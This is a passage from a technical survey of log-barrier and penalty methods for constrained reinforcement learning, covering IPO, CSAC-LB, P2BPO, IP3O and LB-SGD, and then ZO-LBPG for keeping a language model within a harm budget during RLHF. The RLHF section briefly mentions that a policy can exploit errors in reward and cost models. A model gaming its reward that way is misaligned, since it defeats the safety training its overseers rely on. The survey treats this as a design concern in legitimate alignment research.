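Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge the bias but see an advantage in barriers for neural policies, because approaching a curved boundary from inside leads to feasible solutions more reliably. Methods that reach the boundary too early or oscillate around it can also get stuck in local optima that satisfy the budget but earn little reward.

### Starting over budget

The logarithm of a negative margin is undefined, and Liu and colleagues give no procedure for recovering from one. Their own Point-Gather runs in the main comparison presumably began with a negative margin, because a random policy collects about 0.8 bombs, eight times the limit of 0.1.

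Classical interior-point methods find a feasible starting point in a preliminary phase, which minimises the largest constraint violation until it reaches one. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Deep Networks* that, for a neural network, this phase is itself a difficult constrained problem.

OmniSafe handles it with a cap. Its version of IPO computes the multiplier λ = η/h from the measured cost and trains PPO on the combined advantage

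(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

The code sets λ to a fixed maximum if λ exceeds that maximum or is negative, which means the policy is over budget. This corrects the sign error that would otherwise push an infeasible policy further from the feasible region. It also makes the infinite barrier finite, since the multiplier is the same however far over budget the policy is.

A finite penalty does not always bring the policy back within the constraint. In the toy problem, the reward and cost advantages are equal, so the combined advantage is A_r(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). From p = 0.6, the policy moves down if the cap is above 1 and up if it is below 1. In general, the penalty beyond the boundary must increase faster with cost than the achievable reward does. P3O, a later penalty method, relies on this condition.

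### CSAC-LB: a barrier that continues as a straight line

A more principled repair follows the log barrier almost to the boundary and then continues it along its tangent. Kervadec and colleagues devised this extension to impose constraints on image-segmentation networks. In terms of the margin, the penalty is

B(h) = −η log h if h ≥ η²
B(h) = −h/η − η log η² + η if h < η²

The two pieces have the same value and slope where they join. As the cost rises, the penalty grows at rate η/h on the first piece and at the constant rate 1/η on the second, which includes everywhere outside the budget. With η = 0.05, the toy penalty becomes a straight line of slope 20 at a margin of 0.0025. At p = 0.6 this slope outweighs the reward's slope of 1, so the policy returns to p = 0.25, the same optimum as with the ordinary log barrier. Lowering η during training, as in *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised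 segmentation* (2020), reduces the bias and makes the line steeper.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought this barrier to reinforcement learning in a method called CSAC-LB. The method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, so it learns from stored data collected by earlier policies as well as the current one. Two pairs of critic networks predict the future reward Q_r(s, a) and future cost Q_c(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The policy is another network, the actor, which is trained to choose actions with high Q_r and a low penalty on Q_c, and receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. The penalty applies to the predicted cost at each stored state, whereas IPO's applies to the policy's average cost.

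Zhang and colleagues were concerned that the smoothed barrier would still bias the policy inside the budget, so they modified it. Let v = max(0, Q_c − b) be the predicted excess over the budget. Their penalty is

B(1 − v)

Within the budget, v is zero, and both the penalty B(1) and its slope are zero. Just outside, the slope jumps to η. It then rises as η/(1 − v) until v reaches 1 − η², and stays at 1/η after that. Beyond that point the penalty grows only linearly, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as growing exponentially with the violation. Their experiments used η = 0.5, for which the slope starts at 0.5 and levels off at 2 once v reaches 0.75.

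This change removes the barrier bias but also the barrier itself, because CSAC-LB's penalty has no push inside the feasible region. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* identifies that push as the main difference between a log-barrier extension and an ordinary penalty.

It also makes the method sensitive to the units of cost. In the toy problem, the slope of 0.5 just outside the budget is less than the reward's slope of 1, so p keeps increasing until the two slopes are equal, at p = 0.8. Measuring the cost and the budget in units a hundred times smaller raises the slope of 0.5 to 50, and the optimum becomes exactly p = 0.3.

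Zhang and colleagues compared CSAC-LB with three other versions of SAC: one with a fixed penalty in the reward, one with a Lagrange multiplier (SAC-Lag), and one that limits the average of the worst half of cost outcomes (WCSAC). They ran each method five times per task. In a Safety Gym task where a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, the fixed-penalty version and WCSAC had the fewest violations, but only because their robots stayed near the start. CSAC-LB kept its performance over the 3 million training steps, while SAC-Lag learned the task and then deteriorated. Violations were rare, so SAC-Lag's multiplier shrank to nearly zero in many runs.

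The second task was to make a simulated four-legged robot move with as little energy as possible while keeping its speed within 20% of a target. CSAC-LB was the only method to succeed at both target speeds, 0.375 and 0.9 metres per second. It developed a walking gait for the first and a galloping gait for the second. SAC-Lag learned to stand still. At the higher speed, some WCSAC runs broke down numerically about a fifth of the way through training.

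Only the CSAC-LB policy could walk on a real robot without further training. It could not accelerate as it had in simulation, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor modelling of the robot's rubber feet.

These results concern safe convergence. Zhang and colleagues say the method is meant to explore the boundary efficiently, unlike methods that aim for no violations during training. In the journal version, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) guard against underestimating costs by having the actor use the higher of the two cost critics' predictions.

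### P2BPO: a penalty that leaks into the safe side

P2BPO, short for permeable penalty barrier-based policy optimisation, keeps a gentle push inside the budget and is finite everywhere. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, built it on PPO. Let x be the amount by which the surrogate predicts that the new policy will exceed the budget, negative if it stays under. The penalty is the softplus function

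(1/k) · ln(1 + e^(kx))

and its slope is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). The slope approaches 0 deep inside the budget, is 1/2 at the boundary and approaches 1 far outside. The constant k sets how abruptly this happens. With k = 10, the slope is 0.05 at 0.3 under budget and 0.95 at 0.3 over. A very large k gives a penalty that is zero inside and a straight line outside.

A slope of at most 1 is not enough if a unit of cost buys more than a unit of reward. Dey and colleagues therefore describe a penalty weight w that starts low and changes with the measured violation:

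w ← max(0, w + rate × (V_c − b))

This is the update rule for a Lagrange multiplier, although the paper's final objective does not include w. If w multiplies the softplus, the toy optimum has margin ln(w − 1)/k for w above 1. The updates settle at w = 2, where the optimum lies exactly on the boundary. Unlike the plain Lagrangian, this objective is curved at the boundary, and the curvature damps the oscillation between policy and multiplier.

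Dey and colleagues tested P2BPO against eight other methods on eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25, three seeds and 15 million steps per run. The table gives the average return and cost over 128 test episodes for P2BPO, IPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | IPO: return, cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return, cost | P2BPO: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 1175, 54 | 983, 2.4 | 992, 4.4 |
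| Humanoid Run | 4210, 0 | 1496, 0 | 4632, 0 |
| Ball Circle | 734, 32 | 675, 17 | 728, 25 |
| Car Circle | 1276, 41 | 1223, 22 | 1275, 25 |
| Point Goal | 22, 37 | 15, 20 | 12, 27 |
| Car Goal | 24, 42 | 14, 21 | 15, 22 |
| Point Button | 12, 77 | 4.2, 26 | 3.8, 24 |
| Car Button | 6.6, 143 | 0.7, 41 | −0.2, 24 |

IPO exceeded the cost limit in all eight tasks except Humanoid Run, where every method had zero cost. P2BPO exceeded it only in Point Goal, by 2. Dey and colleagues count P2BPO as the best method in the other seven tasks, but some of these wins are weak. In Point Button, the Lagrangian method had a slightly higher return and exceeded the limit by only 1, which is less than the margin of error. In Car Button, P2BPO met the limit but had a negative return.

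In Humanoid Run, with k = 1 the cost rose and fell in waves and the return was poor, while with k = 100 the cost fluctuated sharply around the limit. Dey and colleagues preferred k = 10 and found that small changes from that value made little difference.

### What a finite barrier gives up

| Penalty | Slope inside the budget | Slope outside | Toy optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier, η = 0.05 | η/h, without limit | undefined | p = 0.25 |
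| Smoothed barrier, η = 0.05 | η/h, up to 20 | 20 | p = 0.25 |
| CSAC-LB, η = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, rising to 2 | p = 0.80 |
| P2BPO, k = 10, no weight | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | p = 1 |

With a true log barrier, no infeasible policy has a finite score, so an optimiser that starts within the budget and accepts only steps that raise the true barrier objective can never exceed the budget. With a finite penalty, every policy has a finite score, and enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If the risky toy action earned 30 instead of 1, the log barrier with η = 0.05 would still stop the policy at a margin of about 0.002, but the smoothed barrier, whose slope never exceeds 20, would let it reach p = 1.

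Both repairs have theorems, but these do not restore the lost guarantee. Dey and colleagues show that the optimal value of their penalised problem is within m · ln(2)/k of the constrained optimum. Their proof follows IPO's, with sigmoids as the multipliers, but a shorter proof is possible. At the best feasible policy every x is zero or negative, so each softplus is at most ln(2)/k. That policy's penalised score is therefore at most m · ln(2)/k below its reward, and the penalised optimum has a score at least as high.

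This argument doesn't need convexity, so it also applies to the global optimum of a neural policy. But it only rules out a penalised optimum that scores much worse than the best feasible policy, so the optimum can still score well by exceeding the budget. Without a weight on the penalty, P2BPO's toy objective rises all the way to p = 1, because the penalty's slope is always below 1. With k = 10, the objective there is 0.2999, almost exactly the constrained optimum of 0.3, so the theorem holds comfortably even though the policy's cost is more than three times the budget.

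CSAC-LB's theorem has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues state that the gap is at most 0 but omit the proof for lack of space. The bound holds in the same one-sided sense because feasible policies incur no penalty, and it holds equally for the toy policy at p = 0.8. This short argument does not work for IPO, whose barrier is infinite at the boundary, where the best feasible policy usually lies. IPO therefore needs duality to bound the lost reward.

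### IPO in later benchmarks

The versions of IPO in current benchmarks also have finite barriers, and they have not repeated the success of 2019. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) takes its baselines from OmniSafe, whose version of IPO caps the multiplier. On tasks where robots must run fast without breaking a speed limit, IPO's returns were low. On navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, its returns were among the higher ones, but its cost exceeded the limit of 25. One fixed cap could well be too strong for some tasks and too weak for others. *CSPO* similarly argues that, without careful tuning, penalty methods in general, including IPO, produce policies that either are too cautious or persistently exceed the cost limit.

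Hazra and colleagues blame IPO's low returns on a sharp change of gradient near the boundary. They also describe IPO as penalising a policy only after a violation, which is wrong, since both the log barrier and OmniSafe's version act inside the budget. Their own method, IP3O, replaces the barrier with another smooth penalty. For a predicted excess x and a weight w, it is

w · x if x ≥ 0
w · a(e^(x/a) − 1) if x < 0

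The slope is w over budget and w · e^(x/a) under budget. The under-budget slope shrinks as the margin grows, so the policy gains something from staying under budget but little more from going far under. The constant a sets how far below the budget the slope remains significant.

Hazra and colleagues state that the resulting policies solve the original constrained problem if w is at least the optimal multiplier. In the toy problem the optimal multiplier is 1, but the penalised optimum has a margin of a · ln w, so the statement is true only when w = 1. With w = 2 and a = 0.1, the policy stops at p = 0.23.

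That bias may be useful when cost estimates are noisy. On two running robots, the cost stayed within the limit with a = 0.5, while a = 0.1 gave more reward but frequent violations. Hazra and colleagues used a = 0.1 in the Safety Gymnasium tasks, accepting frequent violations for much higher rewards.

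## Log-barrier policy gradients that prove every iterate feasible

IPO and its successors leave the length of each step to an ordinary optimiser, so a step can exceed the budget. LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent) keeps the true log barrier and computes a step short enough to stay inside it. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) presents the method for problems where the objective and constraints can only be measured with noise, such as tuning a machine without overheating it. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Tingting Ni and Maryam Kamgarpour) then applies it to CMDPs and proves that, under certain assumptions, every policy stays feasible with high probability and the last one is close to optimal.

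### How a step can jump the boundary

With m budgets and margins h₁ to h_m, the barrier objective is B = V_r + η Σᵢ log hᵢ. Its gradient is

g = ∇V_r + η Σᵢ ∇hᵢ / hᵢ

Dividing by the margin strengthens the push away from a boundary as the policy approaches it, but g describes the barrier only at the current policy. With η = 0.05, a step size of 0.3 took the toy policy from p = 0.2 past the budget because the push was computed at p = 0.2, where it was only half as strong as the pull of the reward.

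Very close to the boundary, at p = 0.299, the gradient is −49, and the same step size would move the policy far back into the feasible region. With two budgets, a step that large away from one boundary can carry the policy across the other. A fixed step size small enough for p = 0.299 would make training extremely slow everywhere else, so LB-SGD computes a new step size for every update.

### The step size, term by term

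LB-SGD adds αg to the policy's parameters, with

α = min{ minᵢ [ hᵢ / (2|uᵢ| + √(M hᵢ)) ] / ‖g‖, 1/M_B }

Here uᵢ is the rate at which margin i changes with distance in the direction of g. The gradients of the reward and cost values change by at most M times the distance moved, and M_B is the corresponding constant for the barrier objective near the current policy.

The first term limits the loss of margin. After a move of length z along g, margin i is at least

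hᵢ + uᵢz − Mz²/2

LB-SGD requires the quadratic lower bound on each margin after an update to be at least hᵢ/2, where hᵢ is the current margin. The largest distance that satisfies this is hᵢ / (√(uᵢ² + Mhᵢ) − uᵢ). LB-SGD uses a simpler distance that is never larger, and divides it by ‖g‖ to get the step size. Each update therefore uses at most half of any margin, so a strictly feasible policy stays strictly feasible.

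Earlier log-barrier methods used a limit L on the slope of the cost, which permits a distance of h/(2L). Usmanova and colleagues used a limit on the curvature because it is less conservative. When the policy moves parallel to the boundary, u is zero and the permitted distance is √(h/M). With h = 0.01 and L = M = 1, the curvature limit permits a distance of 0.1, while the slope limit permits 0.005.

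The second term makes the barrier objective rise. If M_B limits the curvature along the step, the objective rises by at least α‖g‖² − M_B α²‖g‖²/2, which is at least half of α‖g‖² when α ≤ 1/M_B. No single M_B works for the whole feasible region, because the barrier's curvature is infinite at the boundary. But the first term keeps every margin above hᵢ/2 along the entire step, and within that stretch the curvature is at most

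M_B = M + 10η Σᵢ M/hᵢ + 8η Σᵢ uᵢ²/hᵢ²

The last sum usually matters most near the boundary. At the current policy, the logarithm contributes a curvature of ηuᵢ²/hᵢ² in the direction of the step. Halving the margin hᵢ multiplies this curvature by four, and allowing for a change in uᵢ during the step doubles it again.

In training, hᵢ and uᵢ are estimates. LB-SGD uses a lower confidence bound for the margin hᵢ and an upper one for |uᵢ|, so uncertainty shortens the step. If the bounds for each budget at each update fail with probability at most δ, all T updates are safe with probability at least 1 − mTδ.

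M has to be known in advance. For a softmax policy, Ni and Kamgarpour derive M = 2/(1 − γ)² when values are not scaled by 1 − γ. This gives about 22 at γ = 0.7 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Since α never exceeds 1/M, long horizons force very small steps. For other policies, they suggest estimating M from sampled trajectories, but the safety proof holds only if M is a true upper bound, and an estimate may be too low.

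### One step on the toy problem

If p itself is the parameter, the reward and cost are linear and M is zero. At p = 0.2 with η = 0.05, the margin is 0.1, the gradient is 0.5 and u is −1.

The first term is (0.1/2)/0.5 = 0.1. A step of that size would move p by 0.05, half the margin. For the second term, M_B = 8 × 0.05/0.1² = 40, so 1/M_B = 0.025. LB-SGD uses the smaller value and moves p to 0.2125. After ten updates p is 0.243, and it approaches the barrier optimum of 0.25 without passing it. Near the optimum, each update closes about an eighth of the remaining gap because M_B is eight times the true curvature.

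The first term determines the step only when the margin is larger than 5η. For example, a single update moves p from 0.02 to 0.16.

Noise slows this down considerably. At p = 0.25, the true margin is 0.05. With 1,000 sampled actions, a lower bound three standard errors below that margin is 0.009, which cuts the permitted step size to about a thirtieth of what the true margin would allow.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

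Training can stall even if the margin stays positive, because the step size shrinks with the margin, and ten halvings leave about a thousandth of the original margin. A smaller margin also requires more trajectories. An error of size σ in the estimated margin changes the barrier gradient by roughly ησ‖∇h‖/h², so the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/h⁴, which is a factor of sixteen each time the margin halves.

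Both papers therefore prove that the margin never falls below a fixed multiple of η. Both proofs assume the extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, which requires that whenever a policy is close to one or more boundaries, a single direction in parameter space increases all the small margins, each at a rate of at least ℓ. The classical version requires such a direction only on the boundary and sets no minimum rate.

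With one budget, the condition requires only that the cost gradient not vanish near the boundary. This can fail for a nearly deterministic softmax policy, whose gradients are all close to zero, although both papers treat it as automatic.

The proof compares two forces. Suppose the smallest margin is well below η. Moving in the shared direction increases every small margin, so their pushes can't cancel, and together they have a strength of at least ηℓ/h_min. The reward and the distant budgets push with a strength of at most about L(1 + 4m/3), where L limits the slope of every value. Once h_min is small enough, the first force wins, and the next update cannot reduce the product of the small margins. One of them can still shrink if another grows, but the halving rule limits how fast. In the version of Ni and Kamgarpour, the result is

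hᵢ ≥ cη for every budget and every update, with c = ( ℓ / (4L(1 + 4m/3)) )^m

Because of the exponent m, c shrinks at least exponentially with the number of budgets. Even in the best case, when ℓ equals L, c is 0.107 for one budget, 0.0046 for two and 0.000125 for three. The number of trajectories needed per update grows as 1/c⁴, so adding a second budget multiplies it by about 280,000. In the toy problem, the guaranteed margin is 0.005, but a policy that starts at p = 0.2 and follows exact gradients keeps a margin of at least 0.05.

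Without the assumption, the guaranteed margin is much smaller. The updates still never lower the barrier objective, and the reward is bounded, so log h cannot fall below a constant times −1/η. The margin is then only of order e^(−1/η), and Ni and Kamgarpour's bound on the number of trajectories per update grows as e^(4/η).

They also give an example where the assumption fails, in which the task is to minimise y subject to y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0. The feasible region narrows to a point at the origin, where the gradients of the two constraints point in exactly opposite directions. The barrier optimum has y = 6η and a smallest margin of 162η³, which is 0.00016 when η = 0.01. Replacing y³ with a higher odd power of y makes the margin smaller still.

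### From a stationary point to a near-optimal policy

For a general non-convex problem, Usmanova and colleagues prove only that LB-SGD finds an approximately stationary point, where the Lagrangian's gradient, with η/hᵢ as the multipliers, has norm at most η. A poor local optimum can also meet this condition, as in the earlier example where a one-weight network gets stuck at p = 0.1.

Ni and Kamgarpour rule such points out with two further assumptions. One is relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix to be at least some μ_F > 0 for every feasible policy. Any parameter change that affects the action probabilities must then affect them noticeably. The one-weight network violates this assumption because the weight has almost no effect on p near the local optimum.

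The other assumption limits the transfer error, ε_bias. This is the average squared error in approximating the advantages by a linear function of the gradients of log π, measured on the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. It is zero for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair, and richer networks tend to reduce it.

Under these assumptions, a small barrier gradient implies a small loss of reward:

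V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ mη + (√ε_bias / (1 − γ)) · (1 + Σᵢ η/hᵢ) + (K/μ_F) · ‖∇B‖

Here π* is the best feasible policy and K limits the gradient of log π. The term mη is the barrier bias, the same amount as in IPO's theorem. IPO's proof needed a Lagrangian that is concave in the network's weights. Ni and Kamgarpour instead use the exact identity between advantages and values, which gives

V_r(π*) − V_r(π) + η Σᵢ (hᵢ(π*) − hᵢ(π)) / hᵢ(π)

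as an average of advantages over the optimal policy's visits. The two assumptions limit that average. Since hᵢ(π*) is never negative, each term in the sum is at least −η, and moving the sum to the other side adds at most mη.

The full theorem also assumes a known starting policy with strictly positive margins and the extended constraint qualification. With high probability, every policy is then feasible, and after T updates the lost reward is at most of the order of

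e^(−Cμ_F Tη²) + η/μ_F + η ln(1/η) + √ε_bias / (ℓ^m (1 − γ)^(2m+1))

where C is a constant. More updates shrink the first term and a smaller η shrinks the next two. Nothing in the algorithm reduces the last one, which comes from the policy class and grows with the horizon and the number of budgets.

The Fisher assumption is restrictive for discrete actions. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies, including those computed by neural networks, violate it as they approach determinism. But the optimal policy can be deterministic when no budget is binding. They suggest confining the parameters to a bounded region, which also excludes fully deterministic policies. Gaussian policies for continuous actions can satisfy the assumption if their variance is fixed.

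### What safety costs in samples

LB-SGD sets η = ε to bring the lost reward down to about ε, apart from the transfer error. It then needs about ε⁻² updates, ignoring logarithms. Because the margins may be as small as a multiple of ε, each update needs about ε⁻⁴ trajectories, for a total of order ε⁻⁶. The stationary-point result of Usmanova and colleagues needs ε⁻³ updates and therefore ε⁻⁷ measurements.

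The table compares LB-SGD with five primal-dual methods, using rates that Ni and Kamgarpour collected. A simulator here can start from any chosen state and action, which a real robot cannot do. RPG-PD is the regularised algorithm of Ding and colleagues.

| Method | Samples | Guarantee on violations | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | ε⁻² | at most ε on average | yes |
| PD-ANPG | ε⁻³ | at most ε on average | yes |
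| C-NPG-PDA | ε⁻⁴ | zero on average | no |
| PD-NAC | ε⁻⁶ | at most ε on average | no |
| RPG-PD | ε⁻¹⁴ | zero for the last policy | yes |
| LB-SGD | ε⁻⁶ | zero for every policy, with high probability | no |

An average violation of zero can hide repeated violations, as in the circling toy example. The closest comparison is C-NPG-PDA, which also works without a simulator and makes a slightly stronger Fisher assumption. Staying feasible throughout training requires more samples than C-NPG-PDA by a factor of ε⁻², which is 100 at ε = 0.1. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether any safe method could avoid this extra factor, since nobody has proved a lower bound for safe exploration.

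The exponents also omit large constants. LB-SGD's full bound contains the factor ℓ^(−6m) (1 − γ)^(−10−12m). In the best case for ℓ, the parts that depend on m largely cancel and leave (1 − γ)^(−10), which is 10²⁰ at γ = 0.99. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible with a polynomial amount of data, but it isn't a practical guide to how much to collect.

### Experiments

Usmanova and colleagues first tested LB-SGD on small synthetic problems against two methods based on Bayesian optimisation. SafeOpt builds a statistical model of the constraints and tries only points that the model predicts are safe. LineBO does the same along one line at a time. LB-SGD reduced η in stages, in effect following the central path.

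On a four-dimensional quadratic problem with linear constraints, LB-SGD needed fewer measurements than LineBO or a faster variant of SafeOpt. It ran in 0.8 seconds, compared with 41 for LineBO and 213 for the SafeOpt variant. On a 20-dimensional problem whose optimum lay on the boundary of the feasible set, LineBO had difficulty finding safe directions of improvement and took 1,038 seconds, compared with 2.7 for LB-SGD. LineBO did well when the optimum was in the interior. SafeOpt searches for the global optimum, whereas LB-SGD may stop at a local one.

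Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD in reinforcement learning on three Safety Gym robots that navigate from camera images. The policy had about 588,400 parameters, and they used five random seeds. They used LB-SGD to train the policy inside LAMBDA, which learns a model of the environment and generates practice trajectories from it. To get a safe starting policy, they first trained each robot to reach a large goal area and then switched to a smaller one.

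After the switch, LB-SGD kept the cost within the limit on all three robots. Under an augmented Lagrangian, which adds an extra penalty to a multiplier method, the cost rose quickly on every robot because the multiplier had to adapt to the new task. LB-SGD ended with slightly lower task performance, which Usmanova and colleagues attribute to limited exploration. CPO was trained separately on each task for 10 million steps (100 million for the four-legged robot) and exceeded the limit every time.

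The safety theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because LAMBDA's learned model biases the estimates and the theorem's assumptions about noise may not hold. The experiment still shows that the barrier update can work well with a large network and imperfect estimates if it starts from a safe policy.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and earns 1 per step once it reaches the goal. The grid has two blocked-off areas. Each visit to one adds 10 to that area's cost, and each area has a budget of 2 for its discounted total cost. The discount factor was 0.7 and η was 0.01. They compared LB-SGD with IPO at three fixed step sizes and with RPG-PD, using ten random seeds.

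All three methods stayed within both budgets, but IPO and RPG-PD needed hand-tuned step sizes to do so. After 4,000 iterations, LB-SGD's policy was about 0.02 from the boundary and RPG-PD's about 0.5. Ni and Kamgarpour take this as evidence that LB-SGD uses samples more efficiently, but LB-SGD used 3,000 trajectories per iteration and RPG-PD only 800, and RPG-PD's budgets were also tightened by 0.1. Well-tuned IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and got closer to the optimal reward. LB-SGD's adaptive step size made tuning unnecessary but was more conservative than this problem required.

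A separate test varied the number of trajectories from 100 to 3,000 at different distances from the boundary. As the theory predicts, policies closer to the boundary needed more trajectories for an accurate gradient, and having too few made the step sizes smaller and more erratic. But for two budgets and these settings, the theorem's formula requires more than 10²² trajectories per update, even in the best case for ℓ. The experiment therefore supports the step-size rule but does not test the guarantee, which rests on the proof.

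### Without a feasible start

LB-SGD cannot provide a safe step for a policy that violates a constraint, because neither the log barrier nor the step-size formula is valid outside the feasible region. A feasible policy can also get stuck if noise pushes the lower confidence bound on its constraint margin to zero, because the permitted step size is then zero.

To handle this in practice, Usmanova and colleagues replace any estimated margin below a small positive constant with that constant. Like OmniSafe's cap on IPO's multiplier, this keeps the barrier gradient finite and pointing towards the feasible region. With a constant of 0.01, the toy gradient at p = 0.6 is 1 − 0.05/0.01 = −4, so the update lowers the cost. However, the theory gives no safe step size for this case and no limit on how long recovery takes.

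Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that estimation errors can occasionally produce an infeasible policy. Later updates sometimes restore feasibility. If they don't, Ni and Kamgarpour return to an earlier feasible policy, collect more trajectories there and take a smaller step. This works after a bad update but not when training starts from an infeasible policy, because there is then no feasible policy to return to.

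Neither paper proposes a preliminary phase with a guarantee. Warm-starting on an easier task, as in the Safety Gym test, provides a safe policy for the second task but does not guarantee safety during the first. With one budget, an alternative is to ignore reward and minimise the cost until the margin is comfortably positive. If the Fisher and transfer-error assumptions also held outside the feasible region, Ni and Kamgarpour's inequality would apply with the negative cost as the reward and no barrier. A small cost gradient would then mean that the cost was close to the lowest the policy class can reach. Every policy before the feasible region was reached would still add to the cost regret.

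In some applications a feasible start is easier to find. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to human preferences in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also assume a feasible start, and suggest using a fine-tuned language model that already meets every safety threshold with some margin.

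## Keeping a language model within a harm budget during training: ZO-LBPG

The log-barrier method can also fine-tune language models, although nobody can measure the reward or cost of a response directly. Chen and colleagues adapt it to learn from people's yes-or-no judgements, in an algorithm called zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient (ZO-LBPG). "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates gradients by comparing the results of nearby policies. ZO-LBPG is designed to keep the model's average harmfulness within a limit at every update, whereas Safe RLHF, an earlier method for the same problem, is designed only to produce a final model within the limit.

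### Safe RLHF as a constrained problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's choices between its responses. Responses should be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats the two aims separately. Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe, then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so unsafe responses should score above zero and safe ones below.

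Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost instead, which makes the task an ordinary CMDP. They set the budget b to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, one response with a cost of 3 and three with a cost of −5 average −3, which meets the stricter budget. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor, HC-RLHF, replaces this constraint with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs.

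Safe RLHF trains the model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier that responds to a moving average of recent costs. The averaging adds to the multiplier's usual lag. Harmful responses still fell from 53.08% of the evaluation prompts with the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adaptive multiplier.

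Later work gives a stronger guarantee for the end of training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the last policy approaches a neighbourhood of the saddle point, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on approximation and sampling errors. Like the similar result of Ding and colleagues, it doesn't guarantee that earlier policies are feasible.

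### A stricter requirement with less information

Chen and colleagues require every policy that runs during training to be feasible, because developers may evaluate, inspect or even deploy intermediate versions. This matters most for a model that learns from live users. The requirement also covers the slightly altered policies that a zeroth-order method runs only to estimate gradients. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee did not have to cover such policies.

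ZO-LBPG has no reward or cost model, since a policy can learn to exploit the errors of such models. It takes its form of feedback from Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Evaluators answer three kinds of question: which of two responses is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single response is harmless enough. Behind the answers lie hidden scores for helpfulness and for each kind of harmlessness. Each average harmlessness score must reach a threshold, and the margin hᵢ is the amount by which it does. (With harmlessness as a negative cost, this is the usual b − V_c.)

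In the standard Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference between two responses' scores, or between one response's score and the threshold. With enough answers to the same question, the share of yes answers therefore gives a close estimate of x. If 75% of evaluators call a response harmless enough, its score is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, above the threshold.

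The theory allows other curves, but the algorithm has to know which curve the evaluators follow. If real people follow a different one, the estimated margin may be biased, and collecting more answers will not correct it.

### Margins and gradients from yes-or-no answers

ZO-LBPG begins each iteration by estimating the margins. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and a panel of evaluators judges whether each is harmless enough. ZO-LBPG converts each response's share of yes answers into a score relative to the threshold, then averages the scores.

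When a panel is unanimous, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an infinite score. Earlier methods clip extreme shares, and the known bound on the resulting error shrinks only as 1/√M for a panel of M evaluators. Chen and colleagues instead extend the conversion curve along its tangents beyond the range of shares that real scores could produce. The bias then shrinks as 1/M, and the remaining error averages out over responses.

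The algorithm subtracts a confidence width from each estimated margin to get a lower bound h̲ᵢ, which goes into the barrier gradient:

g = g_r + η Σᵢ gᵢ / h̲ᵢ

Here g_r and gᵢ are the estimated gradients of helpfulness and of the i-th harmlessness measure. Underestimating the margin strengthens the push away from the boundary, so this error favours safety.

To estimate the gradients, ZO-LBPG moves the policy's d parameters a short distance μ in a random direction v and generates a second response to the same prompt. Evaluators compare the two responses, and their answers give an estimate D of the score difference. The gradient estimate is the average of (d/μ) · D · v over many pairs. This works because a small move changes a value V by about μ(∇V · v), and the average of (∇V · v)v over all directions is ∇V/d.

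Earlier zeroth-order RLHF methods used one random direction for all the pairs in an update. Such estimates are right on average over many updates, but each one points along a single line and may be far from the true gradient, so it cannot be used to certify that a particular step is safe. ZO-LBPG draws a new direction for every pair, so the error of each update's estimate shrinks as 1/√N with the number of pairs N.

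The two responses in a pair also share a random seed, which reduces the differences between them that are due to chance. In the toy problem, suppose a policy takes the risky action whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Policies with p = 0.25 and p = 0.26 act differently only 1% of the time if they share the random number, but 38% of the time, almost entirely by chance, if their numbers are independent. For a language model, the words are sampled using the same random numbers, so the two responses are identical until the policies first choose different words. Reducing chance differences is important because the factor d/μ in the gradient estimate multiplies the variance by d²/μ².

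The step size follows the LB-SGD rule, computed from confidence bounds, so no update uses up more than half of any margin.

### Why the margins need the most data

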